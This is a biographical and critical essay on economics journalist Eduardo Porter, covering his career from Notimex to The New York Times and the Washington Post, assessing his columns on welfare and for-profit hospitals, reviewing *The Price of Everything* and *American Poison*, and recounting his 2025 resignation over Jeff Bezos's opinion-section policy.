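# Eduardo Porter: career, books and writing on automation

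## From physics to the New York Times, 1990s to 2022

Eduardo Porter is an economics journalist. He writes a regular column for The Guardian and essays for *Being There*, his Substack newsletter, according to the Georgetown Americas Institute's *Eduardo Porter*. His longest job was at The New York Times, where he spent eighteen years and his work included a weekly economics column, Economic Scene. The column usually covered poverty, inequality and health care, and occasionally machines and jobs. After the Times, he held shorter posts at Bloomberg Opinion and The Washington Post. He has written two books, *The Price of Everything* (2011) and *American Poison* (2020).

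### Notimex, São Paulo, Los Angeles

Porter, a native of Phoenix, spent parts of his childhood in Mexico and Belgium as well as in the United States. He studied physics at the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México. The Breakthrough Institute's *Eduardo Porter* also lists an M.Sc. in quantum fields and fundamental forces, the theoretical physics of particles and the forces between them, from Imperial College in London. Porter has never made much of his switch to journalism. When Trudy Lieberman interviewed him for the Columbia Journalism Review, he said only that he came to it "in an odd way." The interview, *A New York Times columnist on tackling poverty–and pushback* (2016), covers at length how he works.

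Porter's first job in journalism was at Notimex, a now-defunct news agency owned by the Mexican government, which he calls "my first journalistic home" on his Substack page. According to Porchlight Books' *Eduardo Porter*, he started in Mexico City in 1990 as a financial reporter, then worked as a correspondent in Tokyo from 1991 to 1992 and in London from 1992 to 1996. In 1996 he moved to São Paulo to edit América Economía, a business magazine. Several biographies say he edited the whole magazine, but Porchlight Books says he ran its Brazilian edition, which fits Porter's own description of a Brazilian magazine equivalent to Fortune.

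The Wall Street Journal hired Porter in 2000 to cover Latinos in the United States from Los Angeles. The paper saw this mostly as a business beat about a large population that companies had barely tapped, and expected readers to want to know how Procter & Gamble could sell to it. Porter was more interested in immigration, and pushed for stories about what happened between Anglo America and a new population of Spanish-speaking Catholics, many of them on low incomes. This was an early sign of a preference in his later columns, which present people who are short of money more often as citizens with a claim on the state than as a market.

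### Reporter, editorial writer, columnist

The Times hired Porter in January 2004 to write about the economy more broadly, and he was drawn to inequality, demographic change, women's entry into paid work and the strain between jobs and families. He joined the paper's editorial board in July 2007, left it in 2012 to write the Economic Scene column, and gave up the column in 2018 to return to reporting. American newspapers keep reporting, editorials and columns more separate than an outsider might expect, and Porter did all three at the Times.

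A news report carries the reporter's name but, by convention, not the reporter's opinion. An editorial is unsigned because it states the view of the paper. Kathleen Kingsbury, who runs the Times's opinion section, told her staff that editorials can serve as a "signature voice" in a memo that Roush (2025) reproduced in *Leonhardt returns to NY Times opinion as editorial director*. Porter wrote about business and economics during his five years on the board, but an unsigned editorial is poor evidence of what any one member thinks, so those years reveal very little about his own views. A column is signed and gives the writer's own opinion, and the writer alone answers for it.

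Economic Scene was slightly unusual even among columns because Porter argued a case every week from inside the business section. A Times staff memo in Roush (2012), *Schwartz to join NYTimes economics reporting team*, places "columnist Eduardo Porter" alongside the economics reporters under the deputy business editor. Porter inherited this arrangement. The column's name had been in the paper almost continuously since 1972. For a time, outside economists such as Tyler Cowen and Robert Frank took turns writing under it, until the staff journalist David Leonhardt took it over for his own column, according to Talking Biz News. Porter thought that how much of himself to show depended on the job. In his view, an account of a meeting of the Federal Reserve committee that sets interest rates called for restraint, while an assessment of a Republican plan against poverty had to include whether the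 plan was consistent with the party's tax cuts for the rich.

### Numbers first

"Numbers are my first port of call," Porter told Lieberman. "I'm not very people-y. I'm very number-y." He thought figures made a thesis stronger and harder to criticize. As an example, he said inequality became a major news story because the economists Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez went through historical tax returns and showed that income had not been so concentrated at the top since the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century.

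Porter criticized the standard opening of an American feature, in which a struggling family appears for a paragraph and then vanishes. He thought the family represented a problem without helping readers understand it. He did not object to all stories about people, and he praised the reporter Rick Wartzman for following one woman through thirty years on the minimum wage and weaving the politics of the wage into her story. But a columnist has perhaps a thousand words, and Porter preferred to open with an idea, such as a paradox to pull apart or a claim that sounds slightly crazy. He asked himself what the story was about in ten words. He began one column by saying that something was wrong with pharmaceutical innovation.

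Porter traced his preconceptions to his upbringing in Mexico City, which gave him "a very un-American view" of what government is for, and to schooling in a western European tradition that treats the state as a legitimate means of improving its citizens' lives and checking the excesses of markets. He called the notion of the journalist as a clean slate "stupid" and a disservice to readers, since choosing whom to phone and what goes in the first paragraph already shapes the story. He proposed instead telling readers why each person is in the piece and what his or her motives are. He did not give climate change deniers equal time because he had read the science and concluded they were wrong.

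This is a respectable position, though it requires a lot of the reader. Neither of the two columns that follow mentions Mexico City or a European idea of the state, so a Times reader would have had to infer Porter's prior assumptions from his argument, which is not difficult in either case.

### Does welfare corrupt the poor?

The first of them came out of a conversation with Abhijit Banerjee, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a director of its Poverty Action Lab. The lab tests anti-poverty programs with randomized trials. Researchers choose by lottery which households or villages get help, so later differences between the two groups reflect the help rather than the kind of people who sought it. Banerjee was finding that handouts did not lead to the bad behavior people warned about. Porter decided to pay more attention to poverty and wrote four columns on it in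 a few months.

Porter opens *The Myth of Welfare's Corrupting Influence on the Poor* (2015) by asking, "Does welfare corrupt the poor?" He then shows how widely Americans have believed that it does. Charles Murray of the conservative American Enterprise Institute blamed welfare for youth unemployment and births outside marriage. Franklin Roosevelt, a Democrat, had earlier called it a narcotic, and Bill Clinton, another Democrat, signed the 1996 law that ended the federal entitlement to cash for poor families with children.

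Porter counters this with two bodies of evidence. The foreign evidence comes from Banerjee, who with three colleagues had assessed seven cash-transfer programs in six countries, from Mexico to Indonesia, and found "no systematic evidence that cash transfer programs discourage work". A World Bank report had also found that recipients did not typically squander the money on alcohol and tobacco.

The American evidence is older and messier, and Porter gives it more space. Hilary Hoynes of the University of California, Berkeley, had found in 1995 that welfare payments did not increase single motherhood. Before the reform, about four in ten recipients stayed on welfare for only one or two years, and about a third for five years or more. Robert Moffitt had estimated in 1983 that welfare reduced work by about four hours a week out of 25. The reform's early results looked very good, as many single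 mothers took jobs and child poverty fell. Then the gains faded, and less-educated single mothers went back to working about as much as before. Many researchers later attributed most of the early gains to the boom of the late 1990s and to a larger earned-income tax credit, which tops up low wages. The poorest families had lost their cash benefits and had little to fall back on when the Great Recession came.

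The trials are the column's strongest evidence for cause and effect, but they come from much poorer countries, and a finding from Honduras or Morocco may not apply to an American mother who loses benefits as her wages rise. Porter seems aware of this, since he devotes most of the column to the United States, where he concedes that welfare can discourage work. He calls the effect muted, but four hours out of 25 is 16 percent, which another writer might not call muted. A third of recipients staying five years or more is also enough to matter to people worried about dependency. His figures support the view that the harm is modest and the benefits are real (he cites research finding that cash early in childhood improves health, schooling and adult income). That is enough to undermine the case for harsh reform, but "Myth" in the headline is too strong. Porter's own statement in the text that the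 belief is wrong "to a significant degree" is a better summary.

The column also follows his stated method exactly, including its drawback. It quotes economists and politicians but no one who has ever lived on welfare. Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, soon used the column against Fox News in *NYT Economic Columnist Debunks The Myth That Welfare Corrupts The Poor*.

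### Profit in hospitals, and the age of a study

When asked which of his columns had drawn the most attention, Porter named one comparing for-profit with nonprofit hospitals. He seems to have meant *Health Care and Profits, a Poor Mix* (2013), though most of it is about other things. It opens with two pharmacy researchers who had found, thirty years earlier, that for-profit and church-affiliated nursing homes in southern Wisconsin gave new patients sedatives about equally often, but that the for-profit homes gave more than four times the dose. The economist Burton Weisbrod argued that this was because sedatives are cheaper than staff who keep active patients busy.

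Porter writes that for-profit hospitals are less likely to offer unprofitable services such as psychiatric emergency care, and that one study found death rates rose sharply when nonprofit hospitals converted to for-profit ownership. He then asks how far any country should rely on private business for social needs. The United States was spending nearly 18 percent of its output on health care, yet tens of millions of people lacked adequate access, while Britain covered everyone for 10 percent. He has similar complaints about private pensions, tax breaks for home buyers and bail bondsmen.

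The radio host Rush Limbaugh read the column's opening paragraphs on air, summed them up as "Profit-making leads to more death" and declared capitalism under assault. A writer for the National Center for Policy Analysis (NCPA), a free-market think tank, accused Porter of basing a tirade against profit on a "30-year-old finding". The NCPA writer also got that finding backwards, reporting that the church homes were the heavy users of sedatives, and called the column an editorial. But the writer did make the substantive point that nonprofit hospitals now have to run like businesses and barely differ from for-profit ones. Lieberman, who liked the column, argued in CJR's *Healthcare and the profit motive* (2013) that Porter had not considered how often nonprofit hospitals copy for-profit ones.

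In the interview with Lieberman three years later, Porter raised the complaint about old research himself and dismissed it. He said the study was a good one by top researchers, and his point was that financial incentives affect behavior, a relationship that "is unaffected by the age of the study".

That is fair as a general statement about incentives, since sedatives are still cheaper than nurses, as they were in 1985. But an old study measures how strongly the incentive worked under the payment rules and inspections of its time, compared with the nonprofits of that time, and all of those can change. Newer data is needed to tell whether they have, and the answer differs from one of Porter's claims to the next.

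Jill Horwitz and Austin Nichols's study of about 2,500 urban hospitals between 2004 and 2019 supports Porter on which services hospitals offer. According to Healthcare Dive's summary, nonprofits were 6.2 percentage points more likely than similar for-profit hospitals to offer a service that earns little, and government hospitals were 9 points more likely. The study is also consistent with Lieberman's objection, because nonprofits behaved more like for-profit hospitals in markets that had many of them. Medical Economics noted that Horwitz and Nichols could not say which mix of services was better, so their study doesn't settle the NCPA's argument that some hospitals should specialize.

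The evidence is different for the claim Limbaugh had seized on, about deaths after conversion. In October 2014 Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha published a study in JAMA that found no difference in quality or death rates after hospitals turned for-profit. The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* noted that most of the earlier data, which tended to show higher mortality, came from the 1990s. In the Harvard Gazette's *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014), Jha called ownership status "a distraction" for anyone trying to improve care. Porter could not have known about the study when he wrote the column, but it had been out for well over a year when he defended the column to Lieberman.

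Later research has not settled the matter in Jha's favor either. *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* (McHugh, Lasater and colleagues, 2026) compared 143 for-profit with 798 nonprofit hospitals in ten states. The risk of death within 30 days was 1.13 percentage points higher at the for-profits for medical patients and 0.48 points higher for surgical patients. The researchers attributed 40 to 45 percent of those gaps to thinner nurse staffing, which is close to the explanation Weisbrod gave four decades earlier. But the study compared different hospitals at one moment, rather than the same hospitals before and after a change of ownership, as a study of conversions does, so other differences between them could account for part of the gap. In *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction*, heart-attack patients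 died in the hospital slightly less often at for-profits (6.26 against 6.53 percent) but came back more often within a month, and the death rates exclude deaths after discharge.

Porter's reply answers about half of the complaint. It defends the idea that profit shapes what hospitals do, which the newer evidence supports. It doesn't defend the sentence about mortality, where the age of the data mattered a good deal. Porter is a columnist who turns to numbers first, and citing newer ones would have been a better reply.

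### The last column and the return to reporting

Porter ended his run as a New York Times columnist in late May 2018 with *The Profound Social Cost of American Exceptionalism*. He noted that unemployment had fallen from 8.2 percent to 3.9 percent since he started, and jokingly took credit. He thought his writing had changed almost nothing, least of all what he called America's fundamental paradox, that a country as rich as any in history tolerates social dysfunction no other rich society would accept. Seventeen percent of Americans lived on less than half the median income, more than twice the share in France. Infant mortality was higher than in every other member of the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, except Mexico, Chile and Turkey.

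In his last column, Porter also reported that the hope he had expressed in his first had not come true. In 2012 he had asked why Americans cared so little about the income gap and suggested that they might come to see it as harmful once they realized that it kept people from moving up. Six years later the gap was about as wide, yet the share of Americans satisfied with the chance to get ahead by working hard had risen from just over half to more than three in five.

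He wrote that he would miss the column but welcomed the chance to write in greater depth, "free of a column's weekly demands." For the next four years he was again an economics reporter at the Times, and he published *American Poison* during that time. In June 2022 he left to become a columnist at Bloomberg Opinion, as Roush (2022) reported in *Bloomberg Opinion hires Porter to be a columnist*.

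## The Price of Everything and American Poison

Porter wrote *The Price of Everything* while he sat on the Times's editorial board and *American Poison* nine years later, after he had given up his column. The first is a popular economics book about how costs and benefits steer people who may not think they are buying anything. The second is a history of American social policy, and Porter blames racism for most of its failures.

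### Prices without money

Early in *The Price of Everything* (2011), Porter describes a child in Delhi who picks through a garbage dump for soda bottles that sell for two rupees a kilo. Porter, in New York, can't be bothered to return an empty bottle to the supermarket for five cents. He argues that he and the child choose in the same way. Both weigh what they would give up against what they would gain, and they act differently because she has almost nothing and he is mainly short of time. The book's overall claim is that "every choice we make is shaped by the prices of the options".

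Many of these prices involve no money. Porter uses the economists' idea of opportunity cost, what a person gives up by choosing one thing over another, so the price of marriage includes everything a person would have done while single. He explains the shortage of girls in India the same way. The 2001 census counted 927 girls for every 1,000 boys among children aged six or under. Sons take over the family property and look after aging parents, while daughters need a dowry. If parents weigh costs and benefits, a government can change their incentives, and in 2008 Delhi began depositing 10,000 rupees in accounts for newborn girls from poor families.

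Chan writes in *The Price of Everything*, a short review for the South China Morning Post, that the chapters cover the price of life, happiness, women, work, culture, faith, the future and things given away free. In the introduction, Porter asks why employers pay workers instead of enslaving them. He also cites a study which found that immigration between 1980 and 2000 cut the price of services such as housekeeping by more than 9 percent. The effect on natives' wages was negligible, he says, because poor illegal immigrants mostly compete with one another. He also describes how technology set off globalization by making transport cheaper, and made people fat by making food cheap. The introduction does not discuss machines that replace workers, a later subject of his.

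### What a life is worth

While working for The Wall Street Journal, Porter met a farm worker in Stockton, California, who wanted to bring his two children from Mexico. A smuggler would walk them across the desert for about $1,500 each. Taking them through a border checkpoint on forged papers was much safer but would cost about $5,000 each. The father earned $8 or $9 an hour at most, so the difference came to roughly ten weeks' full-time pay per child.

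Porter stops there, but his calculation can be extended to put a price on a life. If the desert added a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, a father who paid the extra $3,500 would be valuing the prevention of one death at $3.5 million or more ($3,500 divided by 0.001). That risk is an invented number; Porter gives only total deaths at the border, which rose from 24 in 1994 to 725 in 2008. A father who didn't pay might love his children just as much but not have the money.

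Governments do the same arithmetic. The EPA, the American environmental regulator, illustrates it with 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying in the next year by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so $10 million is the "value of a statistical life." According to Kysar's *As the VSL Turns* (2011), the agency's actual figure when Porter's book came out was $7.9 million, or $79 a person for the same reduction in risk.

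The $7.9 million came from studies of how much more employers pay for dangerous jobs, and some critics reject those studies altogether. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, argues, following the economist Peter Dorman, that there is no evidence that workers demand higher wages before taking deadlier jobs. Porter's own example of the girl on the dump supports their view. He writes that she "has little choice" but to risk her life. If so, her low earnings reflect her poverty and reveal almost nothing about how much she values her life.

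The book's example of compensation after a death is the fund for families of the people killed on September 11, 2001. According to Chan, Porter reports that the average payment was $2 million, families of victims who had earned more than $4 million a year received $6.4 million, and the lowest award was $250,000. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein explain the formula in *Dollars and Death*. The fund estimated the wages each victim would have earned until retirement, subtracted what the victim would have consumed, and added $250,000 for noneconomic loss plus $100,000 for a surviving spouse and for each child. The family of a victim with a spouse and two children therefore received $550,000 regardless of the victim's salary, and anything above that depended mainly on salary. Posner and Sunstein's range extends to $7.1 million, slightly higher than Porter's.

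Many families hated this. In a CBS News report, the writer Steven Brill described poorer families asking how anyone could call a husband "worth one-tenth of what this other person is worth". Porter had already met this problem in a memo that Lawrence Summers signed as chief economist of the World Bank. The memo called the logic of dumping toxic waste in the lowest-wage country "impeccable", because workers who fell sick or died there would lose less in wages. Porter thought Summers had a powerful point, since a poor country might well prefer a school to clean air. But he also wrote that wages "are not the only benchmark of people's value." I think that applies to the fund too, because lost wages are a sensible measure of what a household has to replace but not of a person's value.

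### Where prices mislead

Porter was surprised that governments don't use prices more to influence behavior. Taxes had roughly doubled the price of cigarettes since 1990, and the share of American twelfth graders who smoked fell from 28 to 20 percent between 1988 and 2009. Over the same years, cocaine and heroin got cheaper and the share using drugs rose from 16 to 23 percent. He suggested legalizing and taxing drugs, though these two trends are thin evidence for that policy.

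Porter also recognized that changing a price can have unwanted effects. In 2004 the Australian government promised 3,000 Australian dollars for every baby born on or after July 1. Expectant mothers put off planned cesareans, and more babies were born on July 1 than on any other day in thirty years.

His most detailed example is the 55-mile-an-hour speed limit, which Congress imposed in 1974 to save gasoline. A seventy-mile trip took sixteen minutes longer at 55 than at 70. At a production worker's average wage of $4.30 an hour, those minutes were worth about $1.15, and gasoline cost 53 cents a gallon, so a driver had to save 2.17 gallons per trip to break even. Porter says that to save that much, a Chevy Suburban's fuel economy would have had to improve by 22 percent, and a Honda Civic's would have had to double. Drivers ignored the limit and bought CB radios to warn each other about the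 police.

Porter's fuel figures contain a mistake. Over seventy miles, they imply that the Suburban got under 6 miles to the gallon and the Civic got 16. Over a 140-mile round trip, they imply about 12 and 32, which are believable, so Porter seems to have counted the fuel both ways and the driver's time only one way. Correcting this helps his argument, because the Suburban would then need a 56 percent improvement and the Civic would have to run on no gasoline. Leaving out road deaths is a more serious mistake, because slower traffic kills fewer people. Porter puts a price on drivers' time but not on their lives, which is odd in a book with a chapter on the price of life.

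In other cases the price itself is wrong because it leaves out costs that fall on other people. A 2010 Kirkus review of *The Price of Everything* mentions two of Porter's examples. He thinks gasoline is so cheap in the United States that it has encouraged sprawl and pollution, and he blames global warming partly on the failure to charge for damage to nature.

Kirkus found the chapters "not always easy to follow" but almost always interesting. *The Price of Everything* (2012), from the publisher Penguin Australia, quotes praise from the Financial Times and the economics writer Tim Harford. The Week summarized two hostile newspaper reviews. Jonathan Last, in Porter's old paper The Wall Street Journal, called the book "a grab bag of liberal pieties" and said Porter was wrong to attribute the whole fall in American fertility after the baby boom to women going out to work. Martin Sandbu, in the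 Los Angeles Times, asked why anyone would spend hundreds of hours writing a book if price decided every choice, and said most of Porter's anecdotes are about prices failing to steer people.

Porter's definitions give him a reply to Sandbu, because they count an author's satisfaction as a benefit. But if love, satisfaction and habit are all benefits, no choice could contradict the theory, so it predicts nothing. Researchers can test the narrower claim that people change what they do when a price changes, as the Australian mothers did.

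### Why the safety net stayed thin

There are two accounts of how *American Poison* began. Gabino Iglesias's NPR review, *'American Poison' Aims To Show How Race Is At The Root* (KPBS, 2020), traces the book to Porter's move to Los Angeles, where he noticed that race determined where people went to school, church or work. In an October 2020 talk at Fordham University, Porter said he had started by trying to understand why about seven in 1,000 American babies died before their first birthday, three times the rate in Japan, and had not planned to write a book about racism.

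Porter's answer was that Americans, faced with sharing public goods across racial lines, "would rather do without them." He uses "public goods" to mean services that societies pay for collectively, such as schools, unemployment insurance and universal health insurance. Economists usually keep the term for things nobody can be excluded from, such as clean air, whereas Porter's history is largely about excluding people.

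In *What Keeps America from Getting Medicare for All*, a Times essay adapted from the book and reprinted by Portside, Porter starts with Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal in the 1930s. Roosevelt needed the votes of southern Democrats, so Social Security and the minimum wage law at first left out farm and domestic jobs, which employed two of every three black workers. When Lyndon Johnson tried to extend the New Deal to everyone in the 1960s, white support for it fell apart. Medicare and Medicaid, the health programs for the old and the poor, became law in 1965 and were the last big programs of their kind. After that, Porter says, the country turned to prison to manage social problems. By 2016, 679 of every 100,000 Americans were in prison or jail, almost four times the share in 1960.

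The argument ends with the harm to white people, and *The Death of the Exemplary Working Class Citizen*, an excerpt from the book in Literary Hub, gives figures for it. More than twelve white women per 100,000 births died of pregnancy-related causes in 2014, over four times the Dutch rate. Nearly twenty million non-Hispanic white Americans were poor, almost twice the number of poor black Americans.

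Porter's main evidence on timing is fiscal. In 1965 American taxes came to just under 24 percent of national output, about one point below the average for rich countries. Services such as health care, education and child care have since grown by about ten points of output in the other countries, he writes, while in the United States the proportion "has barely budged." The claim about the United States is too strong. In *The American Welfare State in Comparative Perspective*, the political scientist Pontusson (2006) puts American social transfers at 7.3 percent of output in 1960 and 13.4 percent in 1990. The figures come from two different datasets, but that probably doesn't explain a near doubling. Sweden went from 10.8 to 30.8 percent, so a gap did open up in the period Porter has in mind, even though the American safety net also grew.

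### Proposition 13

Porter's best-developed example is California. In 1978 its voters passed Proposition 13, which capped property taxes, the main local source of money for schools. The state then fell from seventh to twenty-second in spending per pupil. By 2015 its fourth graders ranked third from the bottom in the country in reading and math. Porter argues that this happened because older, white voters did not want to pay for the children of brown immigrants. "You're basically building a poor nation with many of these policies," he said in Future Hindsight's *Exclusions in the Social Contract* (2021).

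The decline in school spending is clear enough, but the motive for the vote is harder to establish. The immigration figures in the Literary Hub excerpt, including California's 38 percent share of all new immigrants to the country, cover 1980 to 1990, after the vote. Homeowners with rising tax bills also had a reason to vote yes regardless of the pupils' race. Porter's account better explains why the cap survived. In 2008, when the schools' troubles were plain and most pupils were not white, 57 percent of Californians still supported it.

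Lewis Steel, a civil rights lawyer who admired the book, found a similar weakness in another case. Porter cites Macomb County, Michigan, which swung to Donald Trump in 2016, as evidence of racial hostility. In *Racism Has Undermined the U.S. Safety Net*, Steel points out that Barack Obama had won the largely white county twice. Porter says Obama's election let his white voters believe discrimination was over, which may explain why they felt free to move on but doesn't explain why they chose Trump.

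In interviews, Porter has pointed to Harlan County, Kentucky, where residents used "government" as a dirty word even though the county ranked fifth in the nation for dependence on federal aid. The podcast episode *Threadbare Country* draws on his reporting there. He concluded that many white people would turn down help for themselves to keep it from others.

### How much of the gap is race?

Porter also often compares the United States with other countries. Globalization and new technology hit France, Germany and Canada too, he says, but only the United States crumpled. This is a good reply to people who blame globalization alone, but it doesn't show that racism was the cause, because the United States differs from those countries in other ways, including how it elects its politicians.

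In *Fighting Poverty in the US and Europe* (2004), the economists Alberto Alesina and Edward Glaeser attributed about half of the difference in redistribution to political institutions and the other half to race, according to Harvard Magazine's *Down and Out in Paris and Boston*. Porter's thesis in the Times essay is close to the half about race, though he names neither economist. Sixty percent of Americans thought the poor were lazy, compared with 26 percent of people in the European Union, although the poor were about as likely to move up in either place.

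The race estimate uses an index of fractionalization, the chance that two people picked at random belong to different groups. In a country split 80 to 20 between two groups, the index is 0.32. Across 53 countries, after adjusting for each country's level of development, racial fractionalization accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the gap in social spending between the United States and western Europe. In a separate calculation, proportional representation, in which parties win seats in line with their share of the vote, accounted for about half of the gap.

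Pontusson shows why adding together the two halves of the explanation, race and electoral systems, doesn't settle the matter. The result for race depends on including some thirty developing countries, while the result for electoral systems holds only among rich ones. Within Europe, countries with similarly low racial diversity spend very different amounts on welfare. Japan, which is not very diverse, spent less than the United States in 1990, while Belgium, deeply divided between Flemings and Walloons, had one of the largest welfare states in the world.

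Belgium is a weaker counterexample to Porter's argument than it looks, because the Flemish majority was historically the poorer group, so redistribution did not mean paying for a poor minority. Opposition to redistribution seems to depend on poverty being concentrated among people the majority regards as outsiders, which describes the United States rather well. Pontusson himself accepts that racism was a historical obstacle to progressive politics there.

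A finding by Woojin Lee and John Roemer, whose work Pontusson also discusses, should trouble Porter more. They separated voters who oppose redistribution because they think minorities don't deserve it from voters who want redistribution but choose Republicans for their position on race. The two effects were about equally large. Porter writes almost entirely about unwillingness to share. If Lee and Roemer are right, many white voters were willing to share but had no party that offered both redistribution and the position on race they wanted, which is partly a fault of the two-party system.

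The book was received much more warmly than its predecessor. Iglesias's only complaint was that some passages read like an academic literature review. Penguin Random House quotes Michael Ignatieff, who called *American Poison* "a bracing wake-up call" in The New York Times Book Review.

### From prices to sharing

Porter discusses immigration in both books, but very differently. In 2011 he called the American debate about illegal immigration "itself a discussion about prices". He argued that politicians tolerated illegal immigration because farms and middle-class families wanted cheap labor. He also said briefly that complaints about the cost of immigrants' schooling were weaker than they seemed. In 2020 he asked why voters believed those complaints so firmly that they let their own state's schools decline.

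In *American Poison*, Porter blamed "a lack of empathy" and wrote about parties, laws and the groups they left out. He could instead have said that white voters put a high price on sharing with strangers, following his theory in *The Price of Everything*. Individual choice is a poor guide to public goods anyway, since hardly anyone would buy a school system alone, and voters first have to agree on whom they are buying it with.

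In 2011 Porter suggested taxing drugs and gasoline, but by 2020 he had no similar policy to propose. He told the audience at Fordham University that progressive politicians "must convince Americans to invite solidarity across lines of identity." Three in four baby boomers were white and non-Hispanic, compared with 55 percent of Americans born between 1981 and 1996. Intermarriage and friendlier relations among the young made Steel hopeful. Porter wasn't very optimistic. He expected white voters to use their political power to delay the change, and he disliked the idea of waiting until the 2040s for a country that looked after everybody.

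## Opinion columns since 2022 and the break with the Washington Post

Porter joined Bloomberg Opinion in June 2022 to write about Latin America, American economic policy and immigration, and stayed for about a year. The Washington Post hired him in the second half of 2023 as a columnist and a member of its editorial board. He quit about two years later because the paper's owner had decided which opinions it would print.

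### Immigration and the need for workers

In *American Poison*, Porter argued that many white Americans would rather go without public services than share them. In his Bloomberg column *Economic Necessity Will Ultimately Force Immigration Reform* (2022), the last of three on immigration, he predicted that the same voters would eventually accept more immigrants because the country could not do without the workers. The column came out two weeks after the midterm elections. Republicans had failed to win a landslide, and some groups that support immigrants hoped the next Congress might pass a reform, but Porter wrote that it wouldn't.

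His reasons were mostly historical. The last big immigration reform, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1986, legalized millions of people. It was supposed to stop illegal immigration by punishing employers who hired undocumented workers and giving employers a legal way to hire foreigners. By 1990 the undocumented population was back up to 3.5 million. A decade after the law, the share of Americans who wanted less immigration reached a record, and later attempts at reform by George W. Bush and Barack Obama failed in Congress. Porter thought the politics had become even harder since Reagan's time. Non-white people made up 20 percent of the population then, and their share had since more than doubled, while rural and industrial areas had lost much of their work.

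Turning to the economics, he noted that foreigners made up more than 18 percent of the non-farm labor force, up from less than 15 percent in 2005. The Pew Research Center had forecast that without new immigrants the working-age population would shrink from 173 million in 2015 to 166 million in 2035. Aging Americans already struggled to find nurses and home health aides. Porter concluded that most voters would eventually have no choice but to support reform.

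Porter's conclusion doesn't follow from the rest of the column. He spends most of it arguing that fear of immigrants will not yield to "economic logic", then predicts that it will. Voters who, by his own book's account, let their schools decline rather than pay for immigrants' children might also put up with a shortage of health aides. The Pew forecast is a fall of 4 percent over twenty years, which a country could probably tolerate for a long time. He also took the midterms as a sign that voters can put self-interest ahead of their "darker passions", but he offered no evidence that immigration had decided the result. Two years later, voters returned Donald Trump to the White House. That doesn't refute Porter, because he gave no date beyond "sooner or later", and either he or an editor had added "don't hold your breath" under the headline. His case that immigrants would make the country richer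 is much better than his forecast of how people will vote.

Porter was also wary of optimism about Mexico's economy. When Washington turned against China, business leaders in the northern state of Nuevo León and officials in Mexico City began to expect a boom in nearshoring (moving production closer to the customer). In *Mexico's Nearshoring Bonanza Is Not Yet Near*, Porter (2023) wrote that many Mexican technocrats believed their country would already be rich if China had not got in the way, and described them waiting for each new statistic "with bated breath". He was still based in Mexico City after he moved to the Post, according to a Bloomberg CityLab biography from that time.

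### Bezos's two pillars

In October 2024 Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, who owns the Post, stopped its editorial board from endorsing Kamala Harris for president. Editorial writers resigned and more than 300,000 people canceled their digital subscriptions within days, according to an NPR report (WBHM, *Jeff Bezos' revamp of 'Washington Post' opinions leads editor to quit*), but Porter stayed at the paper.

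In late February 2025 Bezos told the staff that the opinion section would write every day in defense of "personal liberties and free markets". It would cover other topics too, but leave opposing views for others to publish. He wrote that a newspaper with a local monopoly might once have owed its readers a broad range of views, but "Today, the internet does that job." He also based the policy on his belief that freedom, in the economy and elsewhere, was a big part of America's success. Will Lewis, the Post's publisher, said the policy was meant to make clear what the paper stood for, not to side with a party.

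David Shipley, the opinion editor, had wanted a "broader, pluralistic place". He pointed out to Bezos that The Wall Street Journal's opinion pages had followed a similar pro-market policy for decades, presumably meaning that the Post would be late to a position the Journal already held. Bezos still offered to let him run the new section if his answer was "hell yes", but Shipley resigned.

Bezos makes a fair point that readers can find the other side online in seconds, which they couldn't do when a city had one newspaper. This explains why a paper might stop publishing a broad range of views, but not which doctrine it should adopt instead. Bezos relied on his own convictions to choose one.

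Owners have always had a say in unsigned editorials, and Porter had accepted this on two editorial boards, but Bezos's rule also covered signed columns. In March 2025 the columnist Ruth Marcus wrote a piece respectfully dissenting from Bezos's order. Lewis declined to run it, and she resigned, saying this had never happened to her in almost two decades of writing columns. OPB's *Top Washington Post columnist resigns, accusing publisher of killing piece* (2025) also reported that more than 75,000 digital subscribers had canceled within 48 hours of Bezos's announcement.

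The section had no permanent editor until June, when the Post chose Adam O'Neal, the Washington correspondent of The Economist. O'Neal added two commitments to Bezos's two. In a video quoted by Reilly in *The Washington Post has a new Opinion editor*, he said the section would be "unapologetically patriotic" and its philosophy would rest on "fundamental optimism" about the country's future. Fox News reported that he promised "ambitious and thorough" changes in his first memo. In July, Lewis urged employees who did not feel aligned with the paper's direction to take a buyout.

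### The resignation email

In July 2025, Porter emailed his contacts to say he was leaving the Washington Post. He wrote that Bezos and O'Neal were taking the paper down "a path I cannot follow". The Daily Beast made the email public in *WaPo Opinion Writer Rips Bezos for Turning Paper Into 'Dogma'*.

He objected mainly to the Post having a fixed doctrine. He called it a "layering of dogma" that undermines critical thinking, and said it could turn the Post into "something more akin to a church". He counted the promised patriotism and optimism as part of the dogma. A commentator who has committed to being hopeful about the country can't easily report that it is in trouble, which Porter had argued for most of his career.

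He also feared that under the doctrine the section would become "a pamphlet venerating the technological plutocracy", meaning the very rich owners of technology companies, and would take their side on policy. Porter agreed that the market economy was valuable and that technology could help in many ways. But he thought both had downsides, sometimes substantial ones, and wrote, "I don't expect those will get much ink."

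In a passage of the email quoted by Fox News, Porter said he had "no idea to what extent" Bezos was acting out of fear for his other businesses. He thought Bezos might sincerely hold the libertarian views common among technology moguls. The Daily Beast's account was less careful, saying Porter had suggested that fear of Trump lay behind Bezos's decisions. Porter now states as fact on his Substack page that Bezos decided "to repurpose the paper to please Trump" for the sake of more lucrative businesses, though he offers no new evidence there.

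In a 2026 essay excerpted in Reletter's *Being There*, Porter apologizes for still working at the Post in late June 2025 and says Bezos's intentions were "not yet apparent" to him. By then the memo was four months old, and Shipley and Marcus had resigned. Perhaps Porter hoped a new editor would apply the rule loosely.

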